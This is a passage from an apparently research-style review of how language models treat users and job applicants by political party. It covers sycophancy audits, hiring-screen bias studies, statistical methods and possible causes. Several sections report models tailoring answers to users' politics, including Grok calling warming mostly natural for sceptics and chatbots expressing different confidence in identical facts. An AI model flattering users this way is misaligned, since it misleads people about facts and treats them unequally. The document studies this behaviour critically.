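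GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. Timoneda's estimates imply a difference of about 12 points between the liberal and conservative ends of the scale for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and about 24 for Mistral.

The average positions are less reliable for the systems that rarely answered. Claude's are based on 65 answers and Grok's on 122. To test the results, Timoneda counted every refusal as the extreme answer that would most weaken the evidence of accommodation. On abortion, only the evidence for GPT-5.5 held up under this very harsh test. Under a milder test, the evidence held up for every system except Claude.

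DeepSeek and Mistral refused most of the direct questions at the end of the conversation, but their replies had already moved towards users' views while users were still explaining them. By the last of these earlier replies, DeepSeek's average score was 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. An audit that scored only the final answers would miss this shift.

When asked about Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time whatever the user's view, while DeepSeek answered most users and accommodated most positions. Grok leaned against independence no matter who asked. Claude's greater willingness to answer strong conservatives about abortion therefore doesn't extend to every topic.

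All six systems adjusted their answers to the user's taste in pineapple pizza. Even Claude's average rating was 4.5 out of 10 for users who disliked it and 8.2 for users who liked it. So the systems that held back from tailoring their answers on abortion were capable of doing so. Tailoring the pizza answers is harmless, since agreeing with someone's taste in pizza leaves nobody worse off.

Most systems gave the same answer to everyone on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism as firmly to a sympathetic user as to a neutral one. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stated the scientific consensus to every group. Gemma 4 avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics, but in at most 4% of its answers to other users.

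Grok accommodated climate sceptics, which made its answers less accurate. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between 22% and 31% of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Its score was also lower, at 8.35, with users who strongly accepted the evidence, so part of the drop may come from having a long conversation about the subject, whatever the user's view.

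Timoneda had also saved conversations about abortion from February 2026 with an earlier version, Grok 3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed twice, and then it answered liberals most often. It agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 answered sooner. It still sided with strong conservatives but no longer agreed with strong liberals, with whom it averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a test that reported only the average would have shown little change even though liberals were getting very different answers.

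Timoneda's users revealed opinions but never named a party, so most of these differences fall outside the D.C. Code's definition of political affiliation. The users also asked about the same subject they had revealed an opinion on, except for a question about gun control at the end of the abortion conversations. By then, all the systems could place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal, but only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's position on abortion.

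### Party labels and stated opinions

Törnberg and Schimmel did name a party in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", others used "progressive Democrat", and others had no introduction. They then checked whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans:

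| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, which compares the models' answers with the distribution of people's answers, the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Yet both users mostly got their own side's answers, and the Democrat got them more consistently. The models already gave mostly Democratic answers, so they had little room to move further that way. The models with the strongest initial Democratic lean moved most for the Republican and least for the Democrat, which fits this explanation, although six models are too few to establish it.

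The introductions combine party with ideology, so the effect of party alone is unknown. A model might also treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction and answer from that point of view.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, with most models moving further towards liberal users than conservative ones. Compared with its answers to neutral users, Claude Haiku 5.5 moved 0.46 points towards liberals and 0.16 towards conservatives on a five-point scale. The figures for GPT-6 Luna were 0.51 and 0.17. Of the eight models in this analysis, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout moved further for conservatives. The two experiments used different questions and baselines, so the direction of the imbalance may depend on the method, but every model moved towards the user's side in both.

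Ideology affected these ratings much more than race or gender did. After allowing for the other factors, it explained between 10% and 37% of the remaining variation in a model's answers, while no other attribute explained more than 2%. This is partly because ideology is directly relevant to a political question, so it may not matter more than race when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Most people don't state a party label, and a model may respond differently to a label than to an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two separately in 13 models. The models commented on short news items for a user. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine groups in the American electorate, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a paragraph arguing for one side without describing the user.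 Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

A political label alone moved every model towards the group's expected position. But models that responded strongly to labels tended to respond weakly to opinions, with a correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's responses to right-wing and left-wing labels were 15.8 points apart, yet it moved slightly away from the opinions users expressed. Llama 3.3 70B showed a gap of 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions. A test that used only opinions would have made Kimi K2.5 look resistant to accommodating users.

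Some of the most troubling results involved users whose opinions didn't fit their label. When a user labelled a Committed Conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The models stereotyped the user, treating them as a typical member of a group they had just disagreed with. This is harder to defend as helpfulness than agreeing with what the user actually said.

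The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The judges agreed with one another less when a prompt contained both a label and an opinion, and their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). The group descriptions also included traits other than politics, and one described a group as older and mostly White. The prompt identified the user as having the described background, which invites some tailoring.

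Chatbots with a memory can apply a political view from one conversation to later ones. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through its memory or in the settings where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The user with Republican-leaning views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the user with Democratic-leaning views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". This was a small qualitative study, and a change of emphasis may be harmless, but the results show that a user can receive politically tailored answers without mentioning politics in that chat.

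In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions included a statement such as "I am a Democrat". All the models' answers changed to some degree when users described themselves. Among the models they first analysed, the answers from Google's Gemini models changed most, followed by those from Claude and then GPT. The study measured how sensitive answers were to the user's description, and the changes could include harmless tailoring as well as worse answers.

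### Quality, accuracy and non-political tasks

Fu and colleagues also measured whether responses became more one-sided. The judges flagged responses that treated one position as the only defensible one or that left out one side's facts or arguments.

| What the model knew about the user | Only one defensible position | One side left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Group label | 30% | 20% |
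| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Users who revealed their politics got less balanced analysis. The figures combine left-wing and right-wing users, so they show the overall effect of disclosing politics but not whether either side did worse.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts, and recommended different news sources, depending on the user. The users were simulated and never stated their ideology, but revealed it through what they said about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. Differences in confidence are harder to excuse than differences in tone, because a vaccine's safety doesn't depend on who asks about it.

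Unequal treatment would be hardest to excuse in tasks unrelated to politics, but there is the least evidence about these. The closest test of refusals comes from Li and colleagues, who requested restricted information and found no significant effect of the user's politics. They used only five biographies for each side and one old model, so their result can't rule out a modest gap.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that the user's race and gender influenced the medical advice that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave. Both models also gave liberal answers to politically charged factual questions more often when the user was female rather than male. These findings make it plausible that a user's party could affect medical advice too, but the experiment didn't vary users' politics.

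Translation provides some evidence about the effect of party itself, although the party is the speaker's, not the user's. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that language models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left and far right. They also translated the Greens poorly, so quality didn't simply fall with distance from the centre. However, the parties' speeches differ in vocabulary and subject, and some may be harder to translate. A correspondence audit would give the model the same speech under different party names.

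None of these experiments compared the quality of the code or medical advice that Democrats and Republicans receive. Code would be easier to test because software can check whether a program works, so no judge has to grade it. Researchers could store a line about Democratic, Republican or non-political volunteering in the chatbot's memory, then ask it to solve the same programming problems. This would look less like a test than adding the line to each request.

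Such a test would need many problems to detect a small difference. If a model solved 60 of 2,000 problems only for Democrats and another 40 only for Republicans, the gap would be 1 percentage point. McNemar's test would give a *p* of about 0.06, which would leave some doubt about whether the gap was real.

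## What it means for models to disagree

In the 2023 résumé experiment, the first Claude strongly favoured Democrats for IT jobs, while Bard treated the two parties' candidates almost alike. This result could suggest that language models have no general partisan bias, that developers can avoid the bias, or that an applicant's chances depend on which company's model screens the résumé. These conclusions all assume that the models really differ, but audits can also disagree because of chance or because the researchers asked the question differently.

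Models can differ in which group they favour, by how much, and in which jobs. A single model can also change with the wording of the prompt or from one version to the next. Each kind of difference needs its own check against chance:

| What differs | Example | What would rule out chance |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 | Both intervals exclude zero, on opposite sides |
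| Size | In IT, the first Claude had a party gap of 47 points and Bard a gap of under 2 | The interval for the difference between the gaps excludes zero |
| Jobs affected | GPT-3.5's party gap was significant in teaching but not in IT | A test of the difference between jobs, corrected for the number of jobs |
| Prompt wording | Mistral Small's race gap rose from 2 points to 11 with a realistic prompt | The change is larger than repeats of the same prompt produce |
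| Model version | Grok 3 agreed with strong liberals about abortion, Grok 4.3 did not | Both versions answer the same requests several times |

### Separating disagreement from chance

As with comparisons of party and race, a significant gap in one model and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the models differ. Suppose model A favours Democrats by 10 points and model B by 4, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 4 points. A's gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant, while B's is 1, which is not. But the difference between the gaps is 6 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7, so *z* is about 1.1. If both models had the same true gap, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 29% of the time.

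In Gao and colleagues' results, Grok 4.1 Fast's race gap of −0.40 points was significant before correction for multiple tests and Claude 3 Haiku's gap of −0.35 was not. That contrast is misleading, because the two models are only 0.05 points apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B are 5.13 points apart. The numbers of split pairs imply a standard error of about 0.3 for that difference, so chance can't explain it.

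The difference between Claude and Bard in IT is also unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming independent errors, it is at least 3.7 standard errors from zero, even if the four named versions of each résumé count as one and as many pairs as possible were split. So at least one disagreement about party was real, although the developers have since replaced both models.

Chance can also make models appear to favour different parties. If five models all favour Democrats by 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, there is about a 58% chance that at least one estimate will favour Republicans.

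Running many tests adds false positives. The 2023 experiment's main party results came from nine tests, one for each of three models in each of three job categories. If party had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a *p* below 0.0056. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

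Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion considerably. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested 772 job positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, defined as a statistically significant selection-rate ratio below 0.80. The share of positions that met this definition fell from 17.6% to 10.6% after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

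### How much the audit changes the result

*FairFund-Bench* found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking applicants side by side. If the same happens in hiring, many disagreements between published audits might come from whether the models were asked to rate or rank applicants, rather than from differences between the models.

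Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, which judged the same applications in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates that allowed ties. The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the gap between Black-named and White-named job applicants changed between scoring and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

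That interval is too wide to rule out a reversal as large as the one in charitable aid, so the researchers added 12,000 more ranked candidates. They could then rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black-named job applicants. The largest penalty in the aid study was 0.067 places, and they couldn't rule out one of that size in lending or medical triage.

Rewording the instructions in two ways changed the race gap by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The order of the candidates seemed to matter more. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic gap (0.049), but the interval for the difference between the two includes zero. Despite the paper's title, format and wording made no detectable difference in this experiment. Forcing models to choose might have had a larger effect, as it did in *Beyond the Name*.

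Other studies found that format and wording mattered more, mostly for outcomes other than hiring decisions. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), switching between closed questions, rating scales and open answers often changed which of three small models looked more biased. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test.

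*BiAxisBias* (2026) tested models with both reworded and identical prompts. On average, a model's answer changed for 10.5% of items across three wordings of the same question and for 6.3% across three repeats of one wording, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording might be randomness. Each model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across five wordings. The same model ranked first every time, but the middle-ranked models changed order.

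The choice of signal can matter more than the group it signals. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The changes in the answers to Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the correlation was only 0.66 between different signals for the same race. GPT-5.2's legal advice seemed to favour Black users with some signals and disadvantage them with others. An audit of party bias that signals affiliation only through a sentence about volunteering could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that uses a student political club.

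### Reactions to trivial edits

Some models react to almost any change in a résumé. In *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), four embedding models ranked résumés by their similarity to a job posting. When the researchers changed a name to one associated with another race or gender, résumés in the top five dropped out nearly half the time. The models were sometimes about as sensitive to edits that had nothing to do with demographics: using a different name from the same group, adding ten typos, or replacing line breaks with spaces.

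A résumé that drops off the shortlist when its stated party affiliation changes is weak evidence of party bias, because a trivial edit might have the same effect. The auditor also needs to know how often that happens.

But fragility alone would not consistently favour one group. In one test of Mistral's embedding model, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed résumés out of the top results 63% of the time, compared with 28% for the opposite change. The models also favoured different groups. White men were the largest group in the top tenth of résumés for 73% of job postings with Mistral's model, while White women were the largest for 48% with Cohere's.

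*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured gaps between groups separately from instability in individual decisions. Three systems decided how companies should resolve consumers' financial complaints, which language models had rewritten in styles associated with different ages, regions, education levels and social classes. On new complaints, groups' rates of receiving money differed by at most 0.5 points, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Two résumé screeners could likewise have the same gap between parties and still disagree about many individual applicants.

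### Does disagreement rule out a general bias?

Models can disagree even if there is a general partisan bias, because a bias can be general in the sense that it exists on average, without appearing in every model.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), for example, 29 models were tested on hiring for 177 occupations, and some favoured disabled candidates while others penalised them. On average, the models that had gone through post-training chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. A disabled applicant assessed by one of these post-trained models at random would therefore be at a disadvantage on average.

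Models can also disagree in how much they favour the same side. In Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, all the models favoured men, but by different amounts, and the gap between men and women persisted across 48 versions of the analysis.

An average gap close to zero across the models that employers use, with a narrow interval, would be evidence against a general party bias. The average should give more weight to popular models because they screen more people. Three models from 2023 can't provide such an estimate.

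### Does it show that bias is avoidable?

If one model has a party gap and another doesn't, it seems developers could build, or employers could choose, a model without one. The best evidence is Bard, which classified résumés about as accurately as GPT-3.5 and had party gaps below 2 points in IT and construction. This suggests a model could do that task without giving much weight to party, at least in those jobs.

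The conclusion doesn't automatically extend to real hiring, because Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can appear once a prompt includes realistic details.

The fairer model also has to be good at choosing candidates, since random selection would be unbiased too. Wang and colleagues found small demographic effects in models that had not gone through post-training, but those models barely responded to qualifications either.

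A remedy that works for one model may also fail for another. When Priest rewrote every complaint in one standard style, GPT-4o mini's education gap fell by 94% and its social class gap by 87%. The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each outcome instead of text. Disagreement between models can therefore show that a gap is avoidable in a particular task, but employers would still need to test the alternative in their own hiring process.

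### Does the vendor decide an applicant's chances?

For an applicant's chances to depend arbitrarily on the vendor, three things must be true:

1. Different vendors' models reach different decisions about the same person.
2. The differences have no good justification.
3. The model's decision affects who gets the job.

Models can disagree about individuals even when they are equally accurate. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models to predict admission to a selective American university. These were not language models, and they differed only in the historical data used to train them. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

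Different language models tend to reject the same applicants more often than they would if their decisions were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor fits for the job. If all 20 had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%.

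Whether the differences are justified depends on their cause. Employers may reasonably value different skills, so different rankings aren't always arbitrary. In most jobs, there is no such justification for favouring one party or a particular model's writing. Researchers found that models tend to favour their own text over other models' text, although this effect was smaller and less consistent than the gap between AI-written and human-written résumés (summarised in University of Maryland, 2026). An applicant might therefore benefit from using the same model as the employer.

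The third premise depends on what people do with the model's output. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two models' scores to show admissions officers for each of 19,545 applications. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. But the officers reviewed every application, and the university used no score as a cutoff. In Bommasani and colleagues' study, each position received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read them all. The vendor is much more likely to determine an applicant's outcome in that kind of hiring.

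### Different models or one shared model

If employers all used one vendor, applicants' results would no longer depend on which vendor each employer chose, but any bias in that vendor's system would affect them at every employer. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real applications between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that all used software from pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games. The software is not a language model, and the study did not examine party, but it shows how one vendor's decisions can accumulate across employers.

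Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would mean that only about 3% of applicants were rejected from all four. The researchers also used a more careful baseline that allows for differences between positions, and still found more applicants rejected from every position than chance would produce. In Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment, where employers probably used a mixture of methods, the rate of rejection from every position matched what independent decisions would produce.

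The researchers then simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Each of the 939 applicants they simulated would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. With more realistic choices of jobs, applicants needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Overall averages also hid larger racial gaps in some positions. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Yet 26% of Black applicants' applications were for positions where the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Similarly, a vendor could report almost no party gap across all its customers even if some of them rejected applicants from one party far more often than those from the other.

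An invented example shows how the two arrangements could affect party supporters. Four employers each pass 55% of applicants who support the favoured party and 45% of those who support the other, a 10-point gap. Different models are assumed to decide independently.

| Employers' models | Republicans rejected by all four | Democrats rejected by all four |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model that favours Democrats | 55% | 45% |
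| Four different models that favour Democrats | 9% | 4% |
| Two models that favour Democrats and two that favour Republicans | 6% | 6% |

Real language models would fall between the shared model and the independent ones, because their decisions partly overlap. When the models favour different parties, each party's supporters have the same chance overall, but every employer still treats applicants unequally. D.C.'s ban applies to each employer separately, so one employer's preference for Republicans would not excuse another's preference for Democrats.

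*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people jobless. If the number of jobs is fixed and the first employer hires the top candidate, the next employer can hire the runner-up. On this view, the 55% in the table is the share of Republicans who fail an initial screen with a fixed cutoff, and some of them would get jobs once employers moved down their lists. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm.

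These are good reasons not to treat variety as valuable in itself. But a shared party bias could still do harm by shifting jobs from one party's supporters to the other's, even if the total number of people in work stayed the same. The same reasons also strengthen the case for auditing a widely used model first, since fixing it would help applicants at many employers at once.

### An audit that could settle the question

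To find out whether current models disagree about party, researchers should give every model the same résumés. A reasonable design would use six models from different developers, 1,000 résumés from ten occupations, and three wordings of the instructions. Each résumé would have ten versions. One would have no added line, and the other nine would each add a Democratic, Republican or non-political version of a line about volunteering, a student club or a campaign job. This design requires 180,000 decisions, which is manageable given that Keita and colleagues planned nearly 1.5 million requests for their study.

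The researchers should preregister the main test, which means publishing it before they collect any data. For each résumé *r* and model *m*, they would calculate:

*D*(*r*, *m*) = pass as a Democrat − pass as a Republican

A pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, so the average of *D* over all résumés is the model's decision gap. The model-by-party interaction test checks whether that average differs between models. For two models, researchers subtract one model's *D* from the other's for each résumé, then test whether the average difference is zero. This accounts for both models having judged the same résumés. For six models, one joint test can replace the 15 pairwise comparisons.

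Detecting disagreement takes more data than detecting a gap. If 14% of pairs split and the models' errors are independent, 1,000 résumés would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.7 points between two models. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same probability would take about 5,500 résumés. The researchers should state in advance how small a difference they would count as agreement. If they choose 2 points, they could conclude that two models agree only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2 points.

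Repeating identical prompts and making trivial edits to them would show how often decisions change for reasons unrelated to party. The audit also needs evidence that it can detect a bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) notes that studies rarely provide this evidence. Researchers could change a known share of Republican passes to rejections in a copy of the data and check that their analysis recovers the gap. They could also test the prompts and scoring by instructing one model to mark down one party.

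A difference between models that persists across signals and wordings probably comes from the models themselves. If it appears only with the volunteering line, the models may be reacting differently to that line. Differences between occupations need their own interaction test, with a correction for the number of occupations.

Researchers should repeat the audit when developers release new versions, because Timoneda's comparison of two Grok versions shows that a model's treatment of liberals and conservatives can change within months. They should keep the original test and add some unpublished résumés, in case the newer models have learned from the published ones. If the old version is still available, rerunning it alongside the new one would show whether the model changed or the first result was due to chance.

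## Explanations for party effects and for their variation

The first Claude had a 47-point party gap in IT, and Bard's was under 2 points. An explanation therefore has to cover why a model would respond to a candidate's party at all, and why some models respond so much more than others. A cause that all models share, such as text from the same parts of the internet, could account for the first but not the second. Five explanations are worth separating because they predict different things:

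| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training text leans left or links parties with traits | The gap is present before post-training, and models trained on similar text have similar gaps |
| Post-training covered race and gender but not politics | Adding party to the fairness examples shrinks the gap |
| Developers set different policies on politics | Gaps differ by developer and change when a policy changes |
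| The model follows the presumed wishes of the user or employer | The gap reverses when the employer's politics are reversed |
| The party line serves as information about the candidate | The gap shrinks when the résumé gives more evidence of skill and good judgement |

Nobody appears to have run these tests on candidates' party affiliation. The evidence comes from experiments on opinions, on race and gender, and on the internal workings of small models. It makes some explanations more plausible than others but doesn't show which are correct.

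### Training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the raw pre-training text, and 6.3 and 4.5 in two post-training datasets. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

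The documents' positions on eight policy issues closely matched the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only model with data available from every stage, the correlation was already about 0.9 before post-training. However, the comparison covered only eight issues, and nobody altered the data to see whether the answers would change.

A left-leaning training set doesn't necessarily make a model penalize Republican job applicants. An article in favour of rent control, for example, may not mention Republicans. For a résumé screener, it matters more whether the text links a party's supporters with traits such as competence or honesty. Ceron and colleagues did not measure these links.

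*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* measures something closer to familiarity. Lerner and Yvon calculated how well ten models predict text from different parties, using a standard measure called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ *P* / *L*)

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to a text and *L* is the number of word pieces in it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each piece as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. For party manifestos in ten languages, they used a closely related measure to rank five families of parties within each language. A family that always came first would score 4, one that always came last would score 0, and a model that treated them all alike would give each a 2.

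| Party family | Range of scores across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Conservative parties came second on these scores, ahead of liberal parties and those further left, so the scores don't fall steadily from left to right. In European Parliament speeches, the largest Llama model had almost the same perplexity for the main centre-left group (17.7) and the main centre-right group (17.8), and did worse on the Greens (21.0). Post-training hardly changed the order of the parties, which suggests that the order comes from the raw text.

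If familiarity drove hiring decisions, these results would suggest a larger penalty for nationalists than for mainstream conservatives. But they don't isolate Democrats and Republicans, and they concern text written by parties, whereas a résumé with one line about party volunteering is not written in a party's style.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested the effect of party labels in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They asked four models whether each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos was positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared once without a party and once under each of four party names, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". In the more cautious analysis, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely.

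Ten people had earlier done a similar task. In the analysis closest to theirs, the Green label raised positive ratings by 46 points for the models and 22 for the people. The people responded only to the Green and Freedom Party labels, while the models also responded to the label of the centre-left Social Democrats and, in some analyses, to that of the centre-right People's Party.

So a party's name alone can change a model's judgement of identical words. The experiment shows that models have learned associations with parties, and *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) likewise found strong partisan associations in six leading models. But party is a sensible clue to what a vague sentence about immigration means, so the experiment doesn't show that these associations affect decisions for which party is irrelevant, such as whether someone can write software.

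### Whether a model's opinions predict its decisions

Most tests of models' opinions place them left of centre, at least in the United States. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models writing requests taken from real conversations, such as "write a blog about" followed by one of 212 issues. Even when the request was neutral, every model took a consistent position, which could be a balanced one, on more than 70% of the issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'.

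A single left-right score can hide strong positions on individual topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, then compared them with real legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, largely because their strong positions on different topics cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. The researchers had told the models to play a voter, judge or legislator, but the main conclusions held without these roles.

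There seems to be no study of whether models that lean further left also treat Republicans worse, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to think they do. Röttger and colleagues found that later models' positions were remarkably similar, whereas the party gaps in the 2023 résumé experiment ranged from almost nothing to 47 points. If the 2023 models' opinions were just as similar, opinions can't explain why their gaps differed. The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave mostly Democratic answers by default, but all six gave mostly Republican answers to a self-described Republican.

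Testing the idea would require measuring both opinions and party gaps in the same models, and in a fair number of them. The correlation between leaning and gap would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant with six models, or about 0.44 with 20. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so 20 versions of three products would provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated models.

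### What post-training covered

Veldanda and colleagues suggested that developers had trained their models to avoid race and gender bias but had given less attention to other attributes. This fits the first Claude's results quite well, but so does the possibility that the model reacted more to party and pregnancy because the résumés stated them outright and only hinted at race and gender.

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by stating race, gender and disability explicitly. They also compared ten models before and after post-training, which gives the best evidence on what this stage does to hiring decisions. Their published changes imply roughly these differences in hiring rates between otherwise identical candidates:

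| Comparison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Black compared with White candidates | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3% lower | 8% lower |

Post-training made race and gender effects larger in these models, in favour of women and Black candidates. The simplest version of the explanation, that developers removed race and gender effects but overlooked party, is therefore wrong, at least for these models.

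A weaker version of this explanation remains possible, that a model's treatment of an attribute depends on how the attribute is discussed in post-training data. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, slightly less often than race (5.1%) or gender (5.8%). Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Disabled candidates were the only group that did worse after post-training. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only three attributes and one model's data. Nobody has counted examples about treating party supporters equally.

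Post-training also increased the influence of qualifications on the models' decisions by 235% to 352%. Part of the growth in race and gender effects may therefore reflect a general increase in the influence of everything on the résumé. The same would apply to party, so if a party gap appeared only after post-training, it would be fairer to check whether party had gained influence relative to, say, a year of work experience.

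### Overcorrection or the outlook of educated writers

Karvonen and Marks's finding that several models favoured Black and female candidates prompted an online argument about the cause. Some people thought developers had overcorrected. A company faces more bad publicity if its model appears to discriminate against minorities or says something right-wing than if it errs the other way, so it has a reason to overcorrect. Developers may also have expected models trained on raw text to favour White men, and used methods too imprecise to remove that bias without reversing it.

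Others thought a model could come to lean left without anyone intending it. Educated people who write online tend to lean left, so a model trained to write like them may also pick up their outlook. Training a model to be polite and harmless could have a similar effect if those traits go together with left-leaning views in its training text.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's explanation. If the lean came from imitating educated writers, it should be mild and easy for a user to change by prompting, and some participants thought the observed lean was too persistent for that. The objection to overcorrection was that discrimination is illegal in either direction, so a company worried about lawsuits should want a gap of zero. Some participants cited Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a model without the usual bias, and took this as evidence that other developers had trained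 the bias into their models. However, Gao and colleagues' hiring audit found a small race gap in Grok 4.1 Fast, in the same direction as the gaps in most other recent models and similar in size to several of them.

OLMo 3's political positions leaned the same way before and after post-training, which supports the view that models inherit opinions from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison supports post-training as a source of hiring gaps, but it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. During post-training, a model learns both to avoid offence and to write like an educated professional. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by training copies of one model on ordinary helpful answers and adding fairness examples for only some copies.

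Neither account by itself implies a penalty for Republicans. Overcorrecting for race and gender would affect party only if it spilled over, for instance because fairness examples associate one party with prejudice. The inheritance account would explain a penalty only if educated writers thought less of Republicans as workers, as well as disagreeing with them about policy. Both conditions are possible, but neither has been shown to hold.

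### Developers' rules and tests

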